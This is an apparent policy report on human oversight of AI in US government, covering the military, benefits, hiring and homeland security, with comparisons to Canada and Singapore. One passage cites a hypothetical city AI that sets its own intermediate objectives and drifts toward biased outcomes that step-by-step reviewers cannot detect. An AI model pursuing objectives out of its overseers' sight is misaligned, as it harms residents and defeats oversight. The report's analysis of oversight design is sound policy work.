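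*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the guidance is about the future and the official was describing current practice.

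Congress may write some of the limits into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a framework in June that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add detail to it. Weapons would have to:

- allow human supervision, with a way to intervene or end an attack;
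- have fail-safes that permit manual control;
- give operators adequate monitoring data; and
- keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress had not settled the final bill in October 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

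Whether a supplier may set its own limits is also in dispute. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions". The June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In terms of step 6 above, the government wants sole power to change the limits.

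### AI agents

Approving every step an AI agent takes would defeat the purpose of having one, so guidance on agents relies heavily on limits set beforehand. Three documents from 2026 apply this idea.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government published in January, goes furthest in naming actions for people to approve. It asks organisations to set checkpoints where the agent must stop for a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. *Governing agentic AI*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, welcomes the framework, arguing that explicit controls speed up responsible use.

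The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, set up a working group of government officials on the subject. The group's paper, *Governing with agentic AI*, presents the members' own views, not the OECD's. In their general description of agents, a person is "setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step". The members also warn that agents' abilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

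*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) is a guide from the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, for state and local agencies, which OMB's rules do not bind. Its four principles are a clear purpose, reducing known risks, an accessible audit trail, and oversight and ownership. The last means that people own the agent and answer for it, and the playbook also sets out how they should review different types of change to it. Builders who cannot meet every goal should record what they left out and why, and plan to close the gaps. That is realistic for a small team, but an agency could start using an agent with serious gaps if nobody checks the plan.

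Example

A city's AI agent helps people apply for housing support. It may look up the rules, fill in the form and ask for missing documents. It may submit the form only after the applicant has confirmed it, because a false statement could get the applicant into trouble. It cannot reject an application, because it has no access to the system where officials record decisions.

The valve's designers can list the conditions in which it should act, but nobody can write such a list for an agent, because agents, as the OECD group points out, are for open-ended and less predictable settings. Officials can still restrict which records, which accounts and how much money the agent can access.

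These restrictions depend on someone setting them up correctly. The Business Times describes a hypothetical office agent that sends calendar changes to the wrong people because of a misconfigured permission. In a benefits office, the same mistake could send a claimant's medical details to the wrong people.

### Where the argument is strong and where it weakens

The valve is close to an ideal case for automatic action. Sensors can measure contamination, the system can take only one action, and an operator can undo it within the hour. Officials who approve the limits know almost as much about a future closure as they would at the time.

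The exemption in Directive 3000.09 follows the same pattern. It covers weapons that target objects heading for a known place, but not weapons that select people as targets. A missile approaching a ship is easier to describe in advance than a person who may or may not be a fighter. The directive permits autonomous weapons outside the exemption, but requires the senior officials to review them first.

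The payment hold is different because fraud is a conclusion about what someone did and intended, whereas contamination is a physical condition. Officials can authorise a hold whenever the fraud score passes a certain number, but the score is only the system's estimate. The woman who receives her sister's benefit would have a score above that number even though she is innocent.

Limits can make a wrong hold less harmful. Suppose the agency caps each hold at five working days. Its ten officials would have no more time to review each file, but claimants whose files they did not reach would get their money after five working days instead of waiting indefinitely.

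A limit on the number of suspensions does more. If the system could suspend only 100 of the 600 flagged payments a day, the same officials would have 42 minutes for each instead of seven, which is often enough time to call the claimant. The agency would have to pay the other 500 flagged claims or find more staff to read them. The first position involves almost the same trade-off, so the two positions differ little for decisions of this kind.

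Some decisions are even less suited to advance approval. Whether a parent can safely care for a child, or whether a prisoner should get parole, depends on facts that differ in each case. It would be impossible to write a rule detailed enough to cover them all, and a short rule would leave the software to exercise discretion.

### The blank-cheque objection

Critics fear that an official who approves a system once is in effect approving whatever it does later. The official does not see the later cases, and circumstances may change. Vaguer limits also allow the system to do more.

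Directive 3000.09 partly supports the critics. It does not define its main standard, and it lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". It sets no expiry date for the waiver or for an ordinary approval. As the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out in 2023, the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not limit autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

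Outsiders also find it hard to check how the department uses its powers. Nine months after the 2023 revision took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department was staying quiet about its reviews of autonomous weapons.

Supporters answer that advance approval need not give a system open-ended authority. They propose narrow limits, an expiry date and a new authorisation whenever the system or its use changes. An official might, for example, approve no more than 100 holds a day for six months.

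Directive 3000.09 contains part of this answer. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. But the service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, so that service is the first to judge whether the change is big enough. A fixed expiry date for the approval would not depend on that judgement.

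Expiry dates have a weakness of their own, illustrated by a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the memorandum's principles. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Where tests show a low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, so operators can start using the equipment while others finish the longer-term documents.

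A time-limited approval can let officials start earlier with less paperwork, and it can also force a second review. But if officials renew the approval routinely, the expiry date adds little protection.

The same memorandum also bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This saves time where nothing has changed, but a gradual change that nobody reports would not lead to a new review. The memorandum does not change the rules on operating the equipment. These are the terms as first announced, and Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently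 unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

A civilian agency could go further than the Pentagon. Because it has less reason for secrecy, it could publish most of its operating limits, though it might withhold the exact fraud-score cutoff so that cheats could not stay just below it. It could also recertify its limits every year, as M-25-21 already requires for waivers.

Renewing the authorisation for the payment hold would be a formality unless the official knew how many holds had been wrong in the past year, how long those claimants had waited and whether anyone had used the power to stop the system.

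## The case for making the agency prove that its oversight works

Supporters of the third position would not let an agency use a system until it had shown, with those figures, that its oversight works. They would ask for the figures again at intervals afterwards.

They disagree most sharply with the first position. They think requiring human review can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and leaves front-line staff to take the blame.

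### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Ben Green is a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, and his argument covers simple scoring formulas as well as AI. It runs in six steps:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe. Some policies restrict decisions made without a person, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.
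2. This protects people only if the overseers can tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. The evidence suggests that overseers mostly cannot.
4. Attempts to improve oversight, such as explaining the algorithm's output to the reviewer, have not reliably solved the problem.
5. Policymakers still treat the presence of a reviewer as a reason to accept algorithms that they might otherwise reject.
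6. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can point to the official who had the last word.

If all six steps hold, an oversight rule can leave the public worse off than no rule, because without the rule the agency might have had to fix or abandon the algorithm.

Researchers still debate how often overseers fail. The claim that oversight rules help faulty systems win acceptance is harder to test, since nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected without a reviewer. One case that supports it is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk, when passing sentence. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) quotes the court's description of COMPAS as "merely one tool", which a judge may rely on in part and reject in part. That freedom protects a defendant only if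 the judge can recognise a bad score.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports Green on blame. It classifies the ways human review fails, finds that the causes are often outside the reviewer's control, and urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating".

These arguments do not support removing people from decisions. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU AI Act, criticises the Act's assumptions about human judgement but still calls human oversight a necessary safeguard. Green would also keep human oversight where an agency has evidence that it works.

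### Written justification, then public approval

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a justification, which must first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. That depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. The case is easiest to make when a reliable algorithm applies a fixed rule, and hardest when officials must weigh personal circumstances and nobody knows how accurate the algorithm is. The agency must then support its proposed oversight with empirical evidence. A trial in which its own staff use the system on cases with known answers might be enough, but a training certificate or a job description would not be.

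In the second stage, the public reviews the justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. A city council could vote to approve a city's algorithm. It is less clear who would approve a federal system. An agency can invite public comments, but commenters have no veto, and Congress could hardly vote on every use.

Even with better procedure, voters may approve of a system that wrongly suspends benefits, because most of them do not claim benefits. The evidence from the first stage and the claimant's legal rights therefore have to count even when the system is popular.

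Both stages take money and time. For a small agency, a proper trial might cost more than the software. If the AI would have prevented harm, people suffer while the agency gathers evidence. Supporters can limit the requirement to high-impact uses and ask for more evidence where more is at stake. They can also point out that reviewers are expensive, and that an agency that has never tested them does not know whether they are worth the money.

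### What the person is there to do

An agency cannot test its oversight until it has decided what the overseer is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three American law professors, found that rules rarely specify this. They describe a common mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm lacks some human strength, add a person, and expect to get the strengths of both. The combination may instead be as slow as the person and as inflexible as the machine.

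Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may have several of them.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the payment-hold example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances, counter bias | Releases the payment of an honest claimant |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halts all holds after a data fault |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains why the payment stopped |
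| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Speaks to the claimant instead of sending a form letter |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | Answers for a wrongful hold |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Appears in the agency's policy as "the reviewer" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Can approve only so many holds a day |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Remains employed as a fraud investigator |
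| Interface | Link the system and its users | Enters the claimant's documents and reports the result |

Each role needs different powers and a different test. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result, and the agency can count how many wrongful holds she catches. An official who gives reasons must understand the decision but doesn't need the power to change it, and the agency could ask claimants whether they understood her explanation well enough to challenge the decision. An official whose only role is to take the blame needs no powers.

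If a rule doesn't specify the role of the official overseeing an AI system, an agency can comply by appointing someone who performs no useful role. OMB's requirement of "oversight, intervention and accountability" rules out very few roles. Crootof and colleagues want rule-makers to state the role themselves or require the system's designers to state it, with penalties for designers who refuse or give a misleading answer.

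Roles can also conflict, since a reviewer included to protect dignity may make the results less accurate. An agency might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy in sentencing, but it should have to state that it is doing so.

#### Rules for trains, reactors and medical devices

US safety regulators already require evidence about people and machines working together. Crootof and colleagues describe three cases:

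- Railways: designers of automatic train-stopping systems must allow for how much information an operator can take in and keep her from relying too heavily on the machine. Companies must write down their assumptions about human performance, so that they can compare them with what happens in service.
- Nuclear reactors: certain applicants for construction permits must submit a control room design that reflects the latest research on how operators work.
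- Medical devices: makers of some devices must test whether the intended users can use them effectively.

These regulators deal with physical dangers such as train crashes, which are hard to miss, but a wrongful suspension may never come to light if the claimant gives up. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may be less justified where lives are not at risk, and that success is hard to measure when the aim is fairness or dignity.

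### When the agency assesses itself

An agency that has bought a system and announced the savings has a motive to find that its oversight works. Crootof and colleagues made a similar criticism of the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which let providers of many high-risk systems certify themselves. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, can refuse a licence.

They also objected that the draft made nobody responsible for the human and the machine as a whole. The final Act gives the organisations that use AI some duties towards their overseers. But Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the responsibility for dealing with that bias as unevenly split between providers and users of AI.

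Political theorists have an answer to self-assessment that is much older than AI. Democracies earn trust partly by distrusting officials, which is why they have elections, courts and auditors. Institutional distrust applies the same approach to the people who oversee an AI system, whether they decide cases or audit them later. The designers of the oversight assume that these people may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and they don't rely on goodwill to fix either problem. For the payment hold, this could mean that:

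- the agency justifies its choice of overseers and their powers;
- their appointments expire unless someone renews them;
- more than one person decides disputed cases;
- no single body controls the whole process;
- claimants can take the agency to court; and
- the agency publishes its results.

Incentives can make oversight fail even when the overseer has every formal power. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm's risk score before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the score says the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. But according to Crootof and colleagues, a doctor who overrules a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing. Giving doctors more training would not remove that risk.

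M-25-21 applies some institutional distrust by having a reviewer who did not help develop the system comment on the impact assessment. But that reviewer works for the agency, and the official who signs may go ahead whatever the reviewer says. A stronger version would have an inspector general or another outside body repeat the trial on a sample of cases.

### Efficiency pressure and AI agents

Agencies usually adopt AI to save time, and commentators in 2025 and 2026 have warned that saving time weakens review. Commenting on Gmail's spam protection, Green said that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). The ten officials with seven minutes for each payment-hold file face the same problem.

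In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on the system more over time, and that they then missed even obvious errors. He thinks productivity targets and managers' approval strengthen this habit, because questioning the system takes an official more time than accepting its answer.

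A trial in the first week would therefore overstate how well oversight works. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can detect failures after repeated exposure, monitoring over-reliance during use, and checking that officials can use their power to override in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives another reason to repeat the test. People maintain the skills needed for oversight by doing work that the AI now does.

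AI agents raise a different difficulty, because the problem may not lie in any single output. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city platform that coordinates traffic, energy, budgets and policing, and may set its own intermediate objectives. In this example, investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrol where the records show most crime, record more crime there, and so confirm the system's predictions. A reviewer could approve every step without seeing the pattern.

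Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for checking a system's visible results when the real choices are made in its design. He separates administrative errors, such as poor data, from political ones, such as never deciding how much fairness to give up for efficiency. A better reviewer can help with administrative errors, but elected officials have to settle the political question before the system starts. Santoro would then build in limits on what the system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when someone must review it or shut it down.

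His limits resemble those of the second position, and someone has to enforce them. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that federal agencies need someone who has the power to suspend a system and accepts responsibility when things go wrong.

### How this differs from approving limits beforehand

Supporters of both positions want decisions made before the system starts, and an agency could combine the two positions. The supporters disagree about what should happen when nobody knows how well the system works.

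If the evidence is thin, an official who approves operating limits can tighten them and let the system start. Under the third position, the agency must prove its case, so the system cannot start on thin evidence. Tighter limits do not make up for that evidence, since 100 holds a day can be as badly chosen as 600.

Under the third position, the conclusion may also be that no form of oversight is adequate and the agency must not use the system. M-25-21 also prohibits use when proper risk mitigation is impossible, but it lets the agency itself decide whether its mitigation is good enough.

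Requiring an agency to prove that its oversight works is difficult in practice because some evidence comes only from real use. Supporters of the requirement can allow a trial in which staff work as before and the system's recommendations have no effect. A pilot under M-25-21, by contrast, may affect real cases without meeting all the minimum practices.

### What the agency would have to demonstrate

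#### The payment hold

The agency would first name the role. If its officials are there to correct errors, it needs to know how many they correct.

Example

For three months the system flags claims, but the agency pays them all. Investigators examine 1,000 flagged claims in full and find that 400 are honest. Reviewers who do not know these results get the same files and seven minutes for each. They release 100 of the 400 honest claims and mistakenly release 30 of the 600 fraudulent ones. Of the 870 claims they would have suspended, 300 are honest. At 12,000 flags a month, 3,600 honest people would lose their payments.

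The figures are invented, but the agency could learn something from a trial of this kind that it couldn't learn from a record of approvals. The agency could repeat the trial with 42 minutes for each file and a call to the claimant, to see how much the extra time helps. It should also decide beforehand what error rate would make it abandon the system, or it may be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds.

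Michigan shows why a promise of human review is not enough. Its unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its fraud findings to be wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so human review may not explain the whole difference. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. Under the third position, it would also have had to show that the new reviewers' error rate was well below 44%.

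Officials who work without AI make mistakes too, so an agency that demands proof only from a new AI system may keep a worse process in place. Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how AI compares with human decision-makers. Price expects medical AI to do great good and thinks doctors will often fail to improve on it, while Kaminski doubts that algorithms are necessarily a better replacement for flawed human decisions.

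A fair comparison between the AI system and the process it would replace should include the number of people wrongly suspended as well as the error rate. Suppose that investigators working from tip-offs used to suspend 1,000 claims a month and were wrong in 40% of cases. The AI system with its seven-minute reviewers has a lower error rate, about 34%, but it harms 3,600 honest claimants a month instead of 400. It also stops far more fraud, which the agency may weigh against that harm. If the old process is bad, the agency could improve it without AI, for example by calling claimants before suspending their claims.

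#### The valve

Nobody reviews the valve's closure in time, so the agency has no reviewer to test at that moment. The agency would instead need evidence of how often the system misses contamination and how often it raises a false alarm.

People still have roles around the valve, and the agency can test how well they perform them in unannounced drills. Operators must notice a wrongful closure, understand it and restore the water within the 30 minutes allowed for inspection, so they need instruments they can trust. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the instruments showed an open valve as closed, and the staff took steps that uncovered the reactor core. Operators who have not closed a valve by hand for a year may also need practice before they can take over from a failed system.

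Delay is a stronger objection here than for the payment hold, because contaminated water may reach people while the agency collects evidence. The agency can shorten the wait by running the AI alongside the existing equipment and comparing what each would have done. If a simple switch that closes the valve above a fixed reading works as well, the agency has not justified the AI.

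## How agencies decide which decisions an AI may not take alone

An agency must sort its AI's decisions before it can assign reviewers, set operating limits or run a trial. OMB no longer requires agencies to list the decisions that an AI may not take alone, but agencies must still decide whether each use of AI is high-impact. Human oversight, testing, appeals and the other minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, so most of the dispute is about how agencies decide which uses qualify.

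### The federal procedure

Vought did not number the steps in M-25-21, but in practice there are four:

1. Describe the output. The agency identifies what the AI produces and what staff or other software then do with it. In the payment-hold example, the outputs are a fraud flag and an order to suspend the payment.
2. Check the presumed uses. M-25-21 lists 15 categories, from medical diagnosis to forecasting crime. The one on benefits includes detecting fraud, deciding whether someone remains eligible and imposing penalties. The list is not exhaustive, so an unlisted use can still be high-impact.
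3. Apply the "principal basis" test. The agency asks whether the output is a principal basis for a decision or action, and whether that decision or action significantly affects one of the listed interests.
4. Document any departure from the list. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer must give OMB the determination on request, and may later decide that the use is high-impact after all. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows.

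Step 3 is the hardest to apply. According to a footnote, an AI can be part of the process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. Software that finds a claimant's old letters for an investigator would probably fit that description, but software that orders the suspension itself would not.

Under M-25-21, an agency can find that an AI use is high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The memorandum also covers risks that arise when the AI "merely informs" a decision or silently fails to act. For example, a system that sends honest claims to the bottom of a queue can leave people without money even though nobody has refused their claims.

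The list covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision, which is also what the agency has to test in step 3. An agency could therefore argue that a tool that only assists its staff was never on the list, so it doesn't have to write an explanation. The better reading is that the agency must write one for any use in a listed category, because the duty to document would otherwise apply to very little.

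### Why OMB did not write a complete list

When OMB drafted the 2024 rules, some commenters wanted an exhaustive list of high-risk uses, focused on consequential decisions. Others wanted tiers of high, limited and low risk, like those in the EU AI Act. OMB rejected both and gave its reasons in its published response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

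OMB had three objections to an exhaustive list:

- AI and its uses change quickly.
- The federal government has too many different missions for any list to be complete.
- The risk depends on the context, so one label for every agency would work poorly.

OMB therefore combined a general definition with a list of uses presumed to affect rights or safety, and moved the list to an appendix where it would be easier to update. Before adding a use, OMB considered whether federal agencies were likely to adopt it, whether it was specific enough for an agency to reduce the risks, and whether the list already covered it.

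OMB's only reply about tiers was that its own method was "more streamlined". This is a weaker answer, because tiers can increase the required safeguards as the risk increases. With a single threshold, agencies must apply all the minimum practices to a use just above it and none to a use just below it. Vought kept the single threshold in 2025. He also told agencies to manage risk proportionately, but that helps only for uses above the threshold. An agency that wants to avoid the work still has a strong reason to argue that its system falls just below the threshold.

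### The dispute over "principal basis"

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes two experts who criticised the test. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, pointed out that high-impact systems usually combine AI with a human process, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. She thought the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She suggested that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

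Friedler's test would be simpler to apply, but it would cover far more systems. A search tool that helps an investigator find a document is part of the process, and a full impact assessment for every such tool would take staff away from dangerous systems. Some commenters had already complained in 2023 that OMB's draft definitions were broad enough to cover harmless uses.

Agencies seem to have overlooked a middle course that the text of M-25-21 supports. The memo refers to "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so one decision can have several. If an official stops a payment because of both the fraud score and the bank records, both may be principal bases, and the score would still make the use high-impact.

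### The OPM memorandum on hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took a side in August 2026. Its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised agencies that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an appropriate official:

- independently reviews the supporting data;
- evaluates the logic of the decision; and
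- adopts the work that the AI helped to produce.

Kupor accepted that human oversight alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category. His argument is about what justifies the decision. Suppose an AI summarises a job application and suggests that the applicant lacks the required experience. An official reads the whole application, compares it with the requirement, reaches the same conclusion and cites the evidence in the file. In Kupor's view, the application and the official's judgement justify the rejection, not the AI's summary.

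He applied this reasoning to common hiring tools.

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | The responsible official independently reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts the draft without a substantive, documented review |
| Checking applicants' eligibility | An official reviews the full record and bases the decision on it | Officials approve the AI's results without reviewing the record |
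| Scoring and ranking candidates | Each score can be traced to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's own answers, and an official checks and certifies it | The official cannot review how the AI arrived at the score |
| Checking a file before a job offer | The AI only points out missing documents or possible errors, and staff verify them | The output influences a candidate's rank or eligibility |

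Kupor also told agencies to send the Chief AI Officer a written determination for each use they consider not high-impact. Agencies must still meet their other duties for those uses, including veterans' preference and access for people with disabilities. OPM developed these views on hiring in consultation with OMB, but they are not official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

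OPM wanted agencies to use more AI. According to OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and agencies had been "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard.

Alder (2026), *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, who thought the memorandum was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he was concerned that a tool could strongly affect an outcome without being subject to the minimum practices. His "most striking example" was software that assesses and summarises candidates and makes recommendations about them. He emphasised, as Kupor had, that labelling a tool high-impact does not prohibit it.

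Kupor's conditions address part of this criticism, since an official who just signs the AI's recommendation does not meet them. But they are hard to meet without losing much of the time the AI saves. If an official must consider the whole application, the AI can speed up the search for evidence, but the official still has to read the application. An office that cuts its reading time sharply may be relying on the AI's summaries, which would make its use of the AI high-impact.

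An agency also needs evidence that its officials review cases independently, but once it decides that they do, it no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that M-25-21 requires for high-impact uses. Kupor partly addresses this by asking for sampling and quality checks on eligibility tools, and for a new determination if an audit finds that the reviews are not working. A cautious agency would run those checks before making its initial determination.

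Agencies could apply Kupor's reasoning outside hiring. If the payment-hold agency had an official read each file and write her own reasons for each suspension, it could claim that its fraud score was no longer a principal basis for the decision. That would be hard to believe if she had seven minutes per file and followed the score almost every time.

### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's federal rules cover a system that "makes or supports decisions at any point" in the process, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They apply even when an officer makes the final decision. This approach avoids the "principal basis" question and is very close to Friedler's test.

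A department that plans such a system completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with weighted questions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the questions cover the system's design, algorithm, data and impact, and the type of decision. The total score places the project on one of four levels, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). Projects at level 2 or above need peer review.

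The score also depends on how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. A one-week suspension should therefore score lower than a permanent loss of benefits, other things being equal. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, higher levels require more safeguards, including more human involvement in the decisions.

According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, those safeguards are meant to reduce the risks but do not change the level. A Canadian department that added a careful reviewer would therefore have a safer system but the same duties. Under Kupor's reasoning, a US agency that did the same might have no high-impact duties left.

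The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to publish the results of the assessment before the system goes into production. They must review and update the assessment on a schedule, and when the system's functions or scope change.

Scoring requires someone to decide how much each answer counts, and the total can look more exact than the judgements behind it. Departments also answer the questions about their own projects. An older version of the instructions told them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they did not know an answer, so a department that knew little about its system could end up with a low level.

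The level applies to a whole project, so it may also hide differences between decisions. A project that flags, suspends and terminates payments would get one level for all three decisions unless the department assessed them separately.

### Bans at the Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) prohibits its staff from relying on AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement actions (including arrests, searches and seizures), civil enforcement actions or denials of government benefits. DHS issued the rule in January 2025 as part of Directive 139-08, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*.

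A ban is easy to explain. An officer whose only evidence is a facial recognition match knows she may not make an arrest, without having to calculate a score or check a footnote. The directive also covers AI in national security systems, which M-25-21 excludes.

The ban's term "sole basis" covers fewer cases than "principal basis" would. If an officer arrests a man because of a facial match and his presence near the scene, the match may be the main reason but not the only one. The ban would then not apply, although the use would still be high-impact. It is also unclear whether the ban covers the payment hold, because a temporary suspension may not count as a denial of benefits.

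#### The 2026 revision

DHS revised the directive in September 2026. According to MeriTalk, the department's Chief AI Officer may now waive any of the directive's requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must consult relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver cannot override law, regulation or government-wide policy.

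*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He noted that the privacy and civil rights offices do not independently review waivers, that DHS need not notify Congress or the public, and that waivers have no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expected that any competent officer could find a justification for a waiver.

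The requirement to respect government-wide policy does little to protect the ban on using AI as the sole basis for a decision, because M-25-21 contains no such ban. An officer could waive the ban for benefit denials without breaching M-25-21, as long as the agency followed the minimum practices. By contrast, a waiver under M-25-21 needs yearly certification and a public summary. Other law still applies, including the constitutional limits on arrests.

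The revision made two other relevant changes, as MeriTalk reported:

- Human oversight is now mandatory when a use is high-impact. The earlier version required it for safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. A finding that an output is not a principal basis can therefore now remove the directive's requirement for oversight as well.
- Support functions such as translation and transcription do not count as relying on AI as the sole basis for a decision. A mistranslated answer in an asylum interview could still decide the case. M-25-21 presumes that translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency decision, so the minimum practices may apply where the ban does not.

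### What agencies reported

Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses each year, and OMB combines them. The combined inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the 2025 figures, which cover more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies. Agencies labelled 445 of these uses (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, they had labelled 351 uses (16.5%) as rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

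NASA reported 425 AI uses, up from 18, mostly because it began to include research and development, according to FedScoop. This increased the total without adding many high-impact uses, so the lower percentage does not prove that agencies relaxed their judgement.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the two years. Of those with a high-risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

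One of the harder downgrades to accept was for machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. An agent may make every decision about the threats she sees, but she may see a genuine threat too late if the software ranks it too low.

Agencies also used the written exception in step 4. FedScoop reported that OMB's consolidated inventory has 110 uses that agencies determined were not high-impact, although they fall into a category presumed to be high-impact.

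#### The safeguards that agencies declared

Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have a safeguard that it did not report. A benefits agency, for example, may have run an appeals office for decades and still have left the field blank. Reporting a safeguard also does not show that it works.

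The figure combines several safeguards, so it does not show how many uses lacked a declared appeal or fail-safe. It may also be out of date, because several agencies added details around the compliance deadline of 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found a mixed record.

| Agency | What its April inventory showed |
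|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and an independent review incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
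| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |

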